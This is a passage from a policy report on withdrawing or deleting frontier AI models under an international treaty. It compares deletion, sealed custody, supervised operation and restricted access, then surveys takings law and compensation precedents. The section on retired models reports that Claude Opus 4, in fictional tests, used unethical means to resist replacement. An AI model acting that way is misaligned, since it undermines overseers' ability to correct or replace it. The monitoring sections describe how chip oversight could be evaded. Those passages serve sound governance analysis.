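| At deletion | 5 × 10^26 | 146 days | 4 years |
| One year later | 1.7 × 10^26 | 49 days | 16 months |
| Two years later | 5.6 × 10^25 | 16 days | 5 months |
| Three years later | 1.9 × 10^25 | 5 days | 54 days |

Retraining would produce a different model of similar ability. If a government had ordered deletion because of one model's behaviour, as it might with OpenAI's research model, the replacement could behave better or worse. Deletion is therefore somewhat more useful for removing a badly behaved model than for eliminating a level of ability.

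### What does deletion add to the monitoring of chips?

How much deletion achieves depends on whether anyone is watching the chips.

| State of the weights | Chips unmonitored | Chips monitored |
|---|---|---|
| Stored by the owner | Full service could resume within a day or so | Inspectors could detect large-scale use, but might miss use on a few chips |
| Deleted, with no hidden copy | The owner could retrain in about five months | Inspectors could detect retraining |
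| Deleted, except for a hidden copy | Full service could resume within a day or so | Same as for stored weights |

An owner that deleted a Grok 4-sized model and later wanted it back would need about five months and $880 million to train it again. Without monitoring, a dishonest owner could avoid this by secretly keeping a copy. A treaty that relied on deletion alone would therefore put the companies and countries that obeyed it at a disadvantage, and nobody could tell which ones had obeyed.

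By monitoring computing clusters, inspectors can prevent most large-scale use of a model whether or not its weights still exist. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors first determine whether a cluster is running existing models or training new ones. Deletion would then matter mainly if the agreement collapsed. A country that had stored its weights could use the model again almost at once, while one that had deleted them would have to retrain it, giving other countries some months to respond. That delay gets shorter every year unless the agreement also slows research into better training methods.

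Deletion also protects against theft, because a spy or a criminal can't steal weights that no longer exist. The owner and the inspectors usually both want to prevent theft, so the lack of proof of deletion matters less here. An owner who honestly searches for every copy will delete most of those a thief could reach, even if the search misses a few.

Neither deletion nor chip monitoring would reliably stop a group planning a biological attack, which needs only one copy and a few chips.

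## Can a model be kept in custody instead of deleted?

Under custody, a model's weights survive, but someone besides the owner controls or seals them. Unlike deletion, custody lets researchers keep studying the model and lets governments restore it if the cap turns out to have been a mistake. It also gives inspectors a reference copy to compare with suspected fine-tuned versions. But custody shares deletion's main weakness, because an owner who hands over one copy could secretly keep another.

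The table compares four arrangements that stop short of deletion.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can run the model | For what purposes | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed storage | A custodian holds the encrypted file, and several parties share the key | Nobody, unless enough key holders agree | Whatever the key holders approve | Perhaps only when somebody used the model |
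| Supervised operation | The owner, in a declared data centre | The owner and its customers | Anything except banned training and research | Unusual network traffic or power use, or a failed check by inspectors |
| Restricted access | The owner and its cloud providers | Approved users | Approved work, such as finding software flaws | Records of requests, or a tip-off |
| Retention after retirement | The owner | The owner and anyone it admits | Whatever the owner decides | Outsiders would probably not notice |

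### Splitting the key

The owner of a sealed model encrypts the weights, and several parties each receive part of the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. In a three-of-five version, a computer treats the key as a number S, picks two random numbers a and b, and calculates

f(x) = S + ax + bx²

The first holder receives f(1), the second f(2), and so on up to f(5).

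In a toy example, S is 42, a is 15 and b is 7, and the computer keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. The five shares are then 64, 100, 49, 12 and 90. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can work out S. The first three holders would calculate 3 × 64 − 3 × 100 + 49 = −59, and adding 101 gives 42. Two holders learn nothing about S, because every possible value of S lies on some parabola through their two points.

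Suppose the United States, China, India, Switzerland and the treaty's technical body hold one share each. Any three can release the model, and any three can block its release by refusing. The United States and China could not release it without a third holder, or stop the other three from releasing it. They would probably reject this arrangement, since MIRI's draft gives each of them a veto. To restore the veto, the parties could first split the key into three pieces, all of which are needed to release the model. The United States and China would hold one each and the other holders would share the third, so either country could block a release but neither could force one.

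Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a similar idea for AI infrastructure, in which countries hold keys to one another's systems and any country can halt development by withholding its key. Finke hopes for such a system but plans on the assumption that countries won't have one. For stored weights, requiring every holder's consent also means that the model is lost if any one holder loses its share. If each of five holders had an independent 5% chance of losing its share, a key that required all five shares would have a 23% chance of failing, while one that required any three would have about a 0.1% chance.

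The seal is weakest when the parties make the key and when they use it. The computer that creates the key briefly holds all of it, so observers from each side would have to watch the process and then destroy the computer's memory. When three holders open the file, the machine that combines their shares has both the key and the weights. The holders would have to encrypt the weights again with a new key afterwards.

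Negotiators would also have to agree on when to release a sealed model. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that set conditions for ending the treaty altogether. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation created at the start would specify when countries may relax the limits on AI. The same organisation could decide when to release sealed models.

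### Running a model under supervision

MIRI's draft leaves an old model's weights with its owner but requires supervision of the chips that run it. The draft, by Scher and colleagues, would allow continuous checks at every declared data centre by inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and sensors that measure power, heat and network traffic.

The technical body could also slow the connections between chips, because the training methods of 2025 need much faster connections than inference does. Suppose an operator runs a trillion-parameter model on many servers joined by 1-gigabit links, which each carry 125 MB a second. Sending answers to 1,000 people at 50 tokens a second each uses only about 0.2 MB a second. But to train a model together, the servers must repeatedly combine their corrections to the weights. At 2 bytes per parameter, each exchange involves 2,000 GB and takes 4.4 hours, so a run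 with 10,000 exchanges would take five years.

Better training methods could weaken this limit. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described a method that needs about 500 times less communication. With it, the same run would spend about 89 hours exchanging data. MIRI's draft would therefore restrict research on training methods designed to avoid monitoring. Reinforcement learning is also harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because the model spends much of its training generating answers.

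If the technical body decides that its checks can't rule out banned activity, the operator must switch the hardware off, and inspectors verify that it stays off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard complete shutdown as a last resort, but they consider it reliable even in the worst case because an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. Of the eight proposals they compare, seven include on-site inspectors, five include limits on bandwidth or delay, and four include kill switches.

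Scher and colleagues admit that inference is harder to supervise than training. Training has a recognisable pattern of traffic, but a request to find a software flaw looks the same whether the user wants to repair the flaw or exploit it. AI companies already look for users who are trying to make biological weapons, though Scher and colleagues don't know how comprehensive that monitoring is. They also warn that checking inference may become impossible as models improve.

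Inspectors could learn more by reading the requests, but few companies would let a rival country's inspectors read their customers' data. Armed forces and intelligence agencies would object even more strongly, and the draft allows checks at sensitive sites to be less intrusive. Supervised operation is therefore good at stopping an owner from retraining an old model, but much less reliable at controlling how people use it.

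### Who could use Claude Mythos Preview?

Restricted access deals with that problem by limiting who can use the model. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous for general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organisations had access to the model to defend important software. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits.

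The partners sent requests to Anthropic or to one of three cloud companies and did not receive the weights. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) states that Amazon offered the model from a single region in Virginia to organisations on an allow-list. The programmer Simon Willison, who was not on the list, thought the restriction was a reasonable trade-off because it gave trusted teams more time.

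Outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day of the announcement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it regularly since then. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one of them was a contractor for Anthropic, and that the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices. They had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating.

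David Lindner, a security executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If 5,000 people each had a one-in-5,000 chance of letting an outsider in, there would be a 63% chance of at least one leak. The breach also came to light through the press, even though Anthropic controlled the service and could have checked its records.

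Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that by June the programme's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It was also admitting about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, provided they first met security requirements. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By September a Chinese open-weight model could reportedly build attack tools about as well as the restricted model, so the restriction gave defenders a head start of about five months.

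Then the US government took over some of the decisions. Its June order shut off Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that officials let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 American organisations a few days before lifting the controls altogether. In the same week, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) calls the resulting regulation "ad hoc".

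Anthropic has since made the system more regular. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets security teams apply for three levels of access, and biologists have a separate programme. By default, the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to look for misuse.

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. They differ in their safeguards, so anyone who got past Fable's would gain some of Mythos's abilities without approval.

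Anthropic sets its own criteria for approving customers and earns money from those it approves, so it has a commercial reason to approve more. A treaty body need not have that incentive, but it would have to justify each exclusion to its members. Anthropic's 11 launch partners were all based in the United States, and China would be very unlikely to accept such a list. Negotiating a more balanced one could have used up much of the five-month head start.

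Anthropic argued in its objection to the June order that governments should block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Organisations that want access to Mythos could reasonably ask Anthropic to use the same kind of process when it decides on their requests.

### Keeping retired models

Some companies already store models that they no longer sell. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as it exists. It gives four reasons:

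- Some Claude models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to object.
- Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable.
- Researchers can still learn from old models, especially by comparing them with new ones.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. Anthropic calls this its most speculative reason.

The evidence for the first reason comes from fictional scenarios. Claude Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, but it used unethical ones when the testers left it no ethical option. A promise to preserve the weights might reduce a model's motive to act this way, if the model believes the promise. A treaty that required deletion would force Anthropic to break its promise, and later models might then have less reason to believe similar promises.

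If models do have interests, deleting one could be an irreversible wrong, whereas storing it leaves time to learn more. Anthropic interviews models before retiring them, though it accepts that the context can bias their answers. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* reports that Opus 3 said it was at peace with its retirement. Anthropic retired the model in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. It has not promised to do the same for other models, because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models served.

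Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, its current list of retirement dates, still includes the promise to preserve weights. This promise is weaker than custody under a treaty because Anthropic controls the files and doesn't provide for outside inspection. It also doesn't settle who would get the weights if the company closed.

In November 2025, thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's promise went beyond anything he had seen from other laboratories. OpenAI stored the research model it shut down in July 2026, but this does not commit it to keeping its other models. xAI has published the weights of some older Grok models, which preserves them but gives up any control over their use.

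### The smallpox stocks

Smallpox shows how long temporary custody can last. The disease killed up to 30% of the people who caught it. After it was eradicated, two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, kept the last authorised stocks of the virus. According to the World Health Organization (WHO), its member states decided in 1996 to have the stocks destroyed in June 1999.

In May 1999, a month before the smallpox virus was due to be destroyed, the World Health Assembly postponed its destruction. WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2000) records that the laboratories could keep the virus for research until 2002 at the latest. In 2002, the World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised further "temporary" retention because the research was unfinished. Dawn reported that the question came up again in 2011, when the United States and Russia wanted to keep the stocks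 and other countries wanted to destroy them. Both laboratories still have the virus, 27 years after the original deadline.

The case for keeping the virus rests on research into vaccines, tests and treatments. The programme for 2020 to 2023 included sequencing dozens of virus samples and improving diagnostic tests. This work is useful but has no natural end, so the laboratories could always give a reason for another extension. The two countries that held the stocks also most wanted to keep them. A deadline for deleting AI models might slip in the same way if the countries holding the models could also veto decisions about them.

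The smallpox stocks have outside supervision. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* describes a committee with members from every WHO region that oversees all research on the live virus. WHO inspectors visit each laboratory every two years, most recently the Russian one in November 2025 and the American one in April and May 2026. But inspecting these two sites cannot reveal virus stored elsewhere. In 2014, staff found forgotten smallpox vials from the 1950s in a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health.

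Destroying the smallpox stocks has also become less final. In *Construction of an infectious horsepox virus vaccine from chemically synthesized DNA fragments*, Noyce, Lederman and Evans (2018) reported making a relative of the smallpox virus without a sample of it. The project took about six months and cost about $100,000, according to *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era*. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* warns that scientists could probably recreate smallpox in a similar way. Destroying the stocks would still prevent their theft, but it could no longer guarantee that the virus would never return. The possibility of recreating the virus also weakens the case for keeping the stocks, since researchers who badly needed it could make it again.

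Recreating a large AI model costs much more than recreating smallpox. Retraining one the size of Grok 4 would cost about $880 million, which almost no one except large companies and governments could afford. If that cost falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, it would take a little over eight years to reach $100,000. For the next few years, then, deleting a large model is harder to reverse than destroying the remaining smallpox samples.

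### How does custody compare with deletion?

Deletion is the best protection against theft. Sealed storage comes close, because a thief would need the encrypted file and three of the five key shares. A model in service is more exposed because its weights are unencrypted in the memory of the chips running it. Limiting outgoing traffic would slow a theft. A link of 2 MB a second is enough to send answers to 10,000 simultaneous users at 50 tokens a second each, but a thief who used all of it would need more than 11 days to take a 2 TB model. Compressing the model to 4 bits per parameter would cut that to about three days. Outsiders who gain access to a model without taking its weights, as the Mythos group did, are less of a problem because the company can cut them off.

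A host government could also seize the weights or order their owner to run the model for it. Splitting the key among several countries protects a sealed model from this, but inspectors in a data centre could do little more than raise the alarm. MIRI's draft envisages chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely. However, Scher and colleagues estimate that secure versions would take two to five years to develop. The United States or China could also veto disabling its own chips.

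If the agreement collapsed, an owner that had stored its own weights could bring the model back almost at once. A country with one share of a three-of-five key would first have to persuade two other holders to help. Finke recommends that a country give four months' notice before leaving an agreement. Deleting a model the size of Grok 4 would give other governments about five more months to respond, because retraining it would take that long.

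Custody does worst on equality, because somebody has to decide who may use a model that deletion would have taken from everyone. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that only a small number of undisclosed Indian organisations gained access to Mythos Preview. Countries left out of a similar programme would have less reason to sign a treaty that prevented them from training an equivalent. A treaty could reduce their resentment by letting every member propose research on the stored models, subject to approval by an international committee like the one for smallpox research. Sealed storage treats countries more equally, as long as nobody uses the stored model.

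## Would owners of withdrawn models be owed compensation?

An order to withdraw or delete a model takes something valuable from a company that trained it lawfully. Most legal systems make a government pay when it takes property for public use, but the owner usually bears the loss when a government restricts property because it is dangerous. Such an order has features of both, and no court has yet decided a case like this for an AI model.

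### The tests in American law

The Takings Clause of the US Constitution's Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. An owner would first have to show that a model's weights are property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency confidential data to register its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data to approve competitors' products. The Court held that the agency had to pay for this use if Monsanto had submitted the data while the law promised secrecy.

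Model weights probably fit the category of trade secrets better than any other kind of intellectual property. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that copyright requires a human author, whereas a mathematical process produces the weights. Patents cover only specific inventions. A company that keeps its weights confidential can at least claim them as a trade secret.

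The next question is whether the government has physically taken the property or only regulated it. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a federal programme physically took raisin growers' property by requiring them to hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, to keep prices stable. The government must pay for a physical taking however good its reasons are, and this applies to a car as much as to a house.

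For regulation, courts usually weigh three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978):

- how much money the owner loses
- whether the rule upsets reasonable expectations on which the owner based its investment
- the character of the government's action, such as whether it resembles a seizure or a general safety rule

The Supreme Court set a stricter rule for total losses in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), holding that a ban on all economic use of a piece of land normally requires compensation. But it added that an owner of personal property, meaning anything except land and buildings, should expect that "new regulation might even render his property economically worthless". Model weights are personal property, so that remark favours the government.

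The table applies these tests to the main options.

| Order | Closest precedent | Strength of the owner's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted use | *Penn Central* | Weak, because the owner can still sell to approved customers |
| Withdrawal with the weights stored | *Lucas* and *Penn Central* | Uncertain, because the loss may be total but the property isn't land |
| Custody by an outside body | *Horne* | Fairly strong if the body takes control of the weights |
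| Deletion | *Horne* and the bump-stock cases | Uncertain, because the government destroys the property but gains nothing |

Under a use restriction, a developer's claim to compensation would depend largely on what it could reasonably have expected. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, discusses a California law that requires developers to describe their training data. He argues that regulation was at an early stage when xAI invested, so the company could not reasonably assume that none would follow. A government could say the same about a cap and quote Amodei's own view that the release of an unsafe model should be "blocked or reversed". A developer would reply that it expected paperwork and safety tests, which are a much smaller burden than losing a finished model.

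A withdrawn model earns nothing, but a court may not treat that as a total loss. In *Penn Central*, the owners of a railway terminal could not treat the airspace above it as a separate property. A court might likewise consider all of a developer's models together and conclude that the developer had lost one product out of ten. The government could also argue that the owner can sell the model elsewhere. The D.C. Circuit (2024) rejected a takings claim by TikTok partly because the law allowed its Chinese parent company to sell the app. The resale argument would be weaker under an international rollback, since no buyer in a member country could lawfully use the model.

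Custody resembles the raisin case if a treaty body takes the weights and decides who may run them. An order to seal them on the owner's servers is closer to a restriction on use. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might use the Takings Clause to acquire chips compulsorily, with payment, and bring them into monitored facilities. The cost might be small, since companies could keep their chips and most large data centres could stay where they are.

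Deletion is harder to classify. In *Horne*, the government received the raisins, whereas a deletion order would leave nobody with the model. Hattingh points out that the usual analysis is an awkward fit when a law extinguishes a trade secret instead of transferring it, and he knows of no owner who has won a trade-secret case by arguing an outright taking.

### Devices that owners had to destroy

The nearest modern parallel is the US ban on bump stocks, devices that make a semi-automatic rifle fire almost like a machine gun. In December 2018, the government announced that bump stocks counted as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy or surrender them. Owners who had complied sued for compensation.

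Bump stock owners who sought compensation lost at first. The trial court held in 2019 that the government need not pay for contraband or dangerous goods. On appeal, the Federal Circuit ruled against them for a different reason in *McCutchen v. United States* (2021). According to Bloomberg Law's *Department of Justice Bump Stock Regulation Beats Takings Claim* (2021), the court held that federal machine-gun law already limited what the owners had a right to keep. In 2024 the Supreme Court decided that bump stocks were not machine guns, and the trial court revived the case.

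In June 2026, the U.S. Court of Federal Claims let most of a claim by the manufacturer Slide Fire proceed in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*. After the government banned bump stocks, the company destroyed more than 85,000 of them, which it valued at $350 to $1,200 each, or between $30 million and $102 million in total. The court rejected the government's argument that an order to destroy property does not take it. It also allowed claims for the cost of the destruction and for patents that the ban had made useless. Slide Fire has not yet won any money, because the court decided only that its claims were plausible enough to continue.

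This ruling helps owners of AI models in two ways. The 2021 reasoning depended on an existing ban, and large models were not banned when developers trained them. The court also held that the rule on total losses can apply to intangible property such as patents, a question the Federal Circuit had left open in 2014. But other courts may not follow this ruling. A federal district court found no taking in a state's ban on bump stocks, according to *Govt ordering destruction of bump stocks could be a physical taking* (2026), a post on a property-law blog.

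The case also contains a strong financial argument for grandfathering. When Congress banned new machine guns for civilians in 1986, it exempted those already lawfully owned. According to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, it did so partly to avoid paying owners large sums in compensation.

### Would the danger excuse the government from paying?

American courts have sometimes allowed governments to destroy lawful property without paying for it. Virginia ordered landowners to cut down red cedars that carried a disease fatal to nearby apple trees. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court held that the state could destroy the cedars to save the more valuable orchards and did not have to pay for the loss. A government could argue that a model capable of serious cyberattacks poses a similar threat to others. The argument would be stronger for a model that had failed specific tests than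 for one that had only exceeded a compute threshold.

An emergency can be another defence against compensation claims. In December 1941, as Japanese forces approached Manila, the US Army requisitioned several companies' oil terminals and blew them up. According to the Court of Claims' *Caltex (Philippines), Inc. v. United States*, the government paid for the fuel and vehicles it used. The U.S. Supreme Court (1952) held that the government owed nothing for the terminals, which the Army had destroyed to keep them from the enemy.

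*Caltex* would support an urgent order to delete weights that spies were about to steal, but it would be much less help to a government that had spent three years negotiating a rollback. *TakeTok*, a law-journal article about the TikTok dispute, found little case law on whether the government must pay when it bans software for national security reasons.

### Germany's nuclear phase-out

The fullest example of compensation for ending a lawful but risky technology comes from Germany. In 2002, the German parliament limited how much more electricity each nuclear plant could produce before closing. In December 2010, a new government raised those limits enough to keep the plants running for an average of 12 more years. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, parliament cancelled the extension and set fixed closing dates, the last in 2022.

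The energy companies sued. The Federal Constitutional Court's *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016) held that the phase-out was not an expropriation, because neither the state nor anyone else had acquired the plants. Parliament was also free to respond to Fukushima even though the accident had revealed no new danger. However, the court required some form of settlement for two losses:

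- Two companies could not use up the electricity allowances of 2002 before their plants had to close. Parliament had granted these allowances to make up for the original phase-out, and competitors could use theirs in full.
- Some companies had invested in their plants between the extension of December 2010 and the government's announcement of a moratorium on 16 March 2011. They had relied on a policy that parliament itself had just adopted.

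The companies received nothing for the cancelled 12-year extension itself. The court gave the extension little protection because it came from a political decision and not from anything the companies had done.

This reasoning would favour a government that withdrew AI models when a cap took effect. A government that first promised an exemption and then cancelled it would have a weaker case, especially if it had offered the exemption in return for the owners' cooperation. A cap that removed one company's model but spared a rival's might also raise a question of equal treatment.

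Settling the compensation took another five years. Parliament passed a compensation law in 2018, but the Federal Constitutional Court held in *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020) that the law had never taken effect and was inadequate anyway. For example, companies were expected to try to sell their unused allowances to competitors without knowing what terms they would have to accept.

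Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned company, also took Germany to international arbitration in 2012. UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)* records a claim of €4.7 billion. Clean Energy Wire's *Costs rise in Vattenfall lawsuit over German government's nuclear phase-out* reports that Germany's defence had by then cost about €21.7 million.

In 2021 the German government agreed to pay energy companies about €2.428 billion for the nuclear phaseout, according to its *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*, and the companies agreed to end all their legal cases. World Nuclear News' *Germany agrees compensation for nuclear phaseout* breaks the total down into €1.425 billion for Vattenfall, €880 million for RWE, €80 million for EnBW and €42.5 million for E.ON. Vattenfall received about 30% of what it had claimed in arbitration, and the arbitrators never decided whether Germany was liable.

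### Other countries and foreign investors

The European Convention on Human Rights also distinguishes between depriving people of property and controlling its use. Deprivation normally requires compensation, while controls must strike a fair balance between the owner and the public. After Britain banned most handguns in 1997, it paid for the guns but not for dealers' lost future business. The European Court of Human Rights rejected one dealer's complaint in *Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd v. United Kingdom* (2000). A developer might similarly receive something for its weights but nothing for the sales it had hoped to make.

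China's constitution lets the state expropriate private property in the public interest and provides for compensation. Its Administrative Licensing Law also requires compensation when an authority withdraws a valid licence because the law or circumstances have changed. But Chinese courts cannot strike down national legislation, so a developer such as DeepSeek would depend largely on what the government chose to offer.

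Foreign investors may have a separate claim under an investment treaty, as Vattenfall did. These treaties would be little help to most AI developers, because a company generally cannot use one against its own government, and the United States and China have no such treaty with each other. A foreign fund that owned shares in an American developer might have a claim if its home country had a suitable treaty with the United States. The rules are narrower still within the EU. Law360's *Investors' $1.4B Euro ICSID Claim Ended After German Court Bars Intra-EU Claims* (2024) reports that two investors dropped a case over the Dutch ban on coal power after Germany's highest court found that such claims are not allowed between EU investors and member states. A treaty on AI could reduce the uncertainty by stating how its members will handle investors' claims.

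### How much is a banned model worth?

The amount of compensation would depend on how a court valued the model. American courts normally award the property's market value at the time of the taking. A model that nobody may run would have a market value of zero, so a court would have to estimate what it would have been worth without the ban.

In an invented example, a company has spent $1 billion training a model. Without a cap, it expects profits of $1.5 billion next year and $0.5 billion the year after, when rivals will overtake it. With a cap that exempts its model, it could earn $3 billion a year for five years, because nobody else could train a model as large. The table discounts future profits at 10% a year.

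| Basis of payment | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Training cost | Money already spent | $1.0 billion |
| Expected profit without a cap | 1.5 ÷ 1.1 + 0.5 ÷ 1.1² | $1.8 billion |
| Value with the scarcity that the cap creates | 3 ÷ 1.1 + 3 ÷ 1.1² + … + 3 ÷ 1.1⁵ | $11.4 billion |

The owner has a weak case for the largest figure, which includes scarcity value. If the government withdraws every model above the cap on the day it takes effect, none of them will ever have scarcity value. They could gain it if the government exempts them first and withdraws them later. But in *United States v. Cors* (1949), which concerned a tugboat requisitioned in wartime, the Supreme Court refused to make the government pay for a price rise that its own demand had caused. Scarcity from a cap is different, but a court might well apply the same principle. The German court's treatment of the cancelled 12-year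 extension also weakens the owner's case.

The line between training cost and expected profit is less clear. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims would not compensate Slide Fire for lost revenue, only for the property. But a buyer would pay for a model because of the profits it might bring, so its estimated market value would largely reflect those profits.

Training cost is easier to check, but compensation based on it would overpay for obsolete models. Repeating GPT-4's training computation, for example, would cost about $35 million at $2.50 per chip-hour, but developers can now train a stronger model for less. A company that had wasted computation would also receive more than one that had used it well.

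People also disagree about how much compensation developers deserve. Senator Bernie Sanders argues that they built their models on other people's work, mostly without permission or payment. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a law blog, replies that his plan to take part of the industry's wealth would violate the Takings Clause. No court has decided whether the origin of the training data would reduce what a government owes for a withdrawn model.

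### Ways to pay

A government could pay more than the law requires in order to gain the owners' cooperation, or pay in something other than cash.

| Design | What the owner in the example would get | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | Nothing | Owners sue, lobby against the cap or hide copies |
| Training cost only | $1 billion | Overpays for old and wasteful models |
| Two-year phase-out | At least the $1.8 billion it expected | The model stays in service for two years |
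| Industry fund | Whatever the fund's rules allow | Developers of permitted models resist the levy |
| Paid surrender | A fixed price | The owner may keep a copy |

A phase-out costs taxpayers nothing, and the German court accepted longer running times as an alternative to money. Phase-outs suit AI models better than power plants because models lose their value so quickly. In the example, one year's notice would preserve about three-quarters of the expected profit. The owner might earn more than it expected, since the cap would already be keeping larger rivals off the market. A cash payment would make more sense for a model that is too dangerous to leave in service.

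An industry fund would collect money from companies that gain customers when models are withdrawn. The United States did something similar when it ended tobacco quotas in 2004. Tobacco companies financed about $10 billion in payments to quota owners and growers over ten years.

Gun buybacks show that paying owners to surrender property can work quickly or barely work. After a mass shooting in 1996, Australia banned many rifles and shotguns. Its constitution requires "just terms" when the federal government acquires property, so Australia published price lists and paid about A$304 million for roughly 640,000 guns. A temporary increase in a health levy on income covered the cost. Owners surrendered most of the guns over about a year.

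Canada banned about 1,500 models of firearm in May 2020, but repeatedly extended how long owners could keep them locked away. Its constitution doesn't guarantee compensation for property, so payment was a political choice. A trial buyback in Cape Breton in autumn 2025 collected 25 of the 200 guns officials had planned for. The long delay gave owners time to organise and to hope that a new government would drop the ban.

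Paying for weights in instalments would reduce the owner's temptation to keep a copy. If the government paid $1 billion in equal annual instalments over ten years and inspectors found a copy after the third payment, the owner would lose the remaining $700 million.

Lawmakers should include a procedure for deciding compensation claims, whatever the design. Musser notes that a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law on tobacco companies' secret formulas because it offered no way to claim compensation. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a system that sent companies to arbitration first.

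### Which losses should a government refuse to cover?

A full rollback removes developers' incentive to rush, but a promise to repay training costs would partly restore it. A developer could spend $1 billion training a model in the hope of an exemption and get the money back if it didn't receive one. The simplest remedy is to pay nothing for models trained after governments announce negotiations. Similarly, the German court protected investments made before the March 2011 moratorium but not later ones.

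Under American law, customers would probably receive no compensation from the government. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims cites Huntleigh, a company that screened airline passengers until the government took over airport security after the September 2001 attacks. Huntleigh lost its airline contracts but had no claim, because the new rules were not aimed at its property. A hospital that had built software on a withdrawn model would be in much the same position. It could seek compensation under its contract with the developer, but developers often reserve the right to retire models.

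Open-weight developers would have little to claim, because a trade secret ceases to exist once its owner publishes it. Meta might lose some business if a government banned Llama 3.1-405B, but it could hardly demand the price of weights it had given away. People who downloaded the weights for free could not show much of a loss either. A firm that had fine-tuned the model on its own confidential data would have a better case, since its version of the weights might still be a trade secret. Under a ban on possession as broad as Miotti's, there could be thousands of such firms, and the government would not know who most of them were until they claimed compensation.
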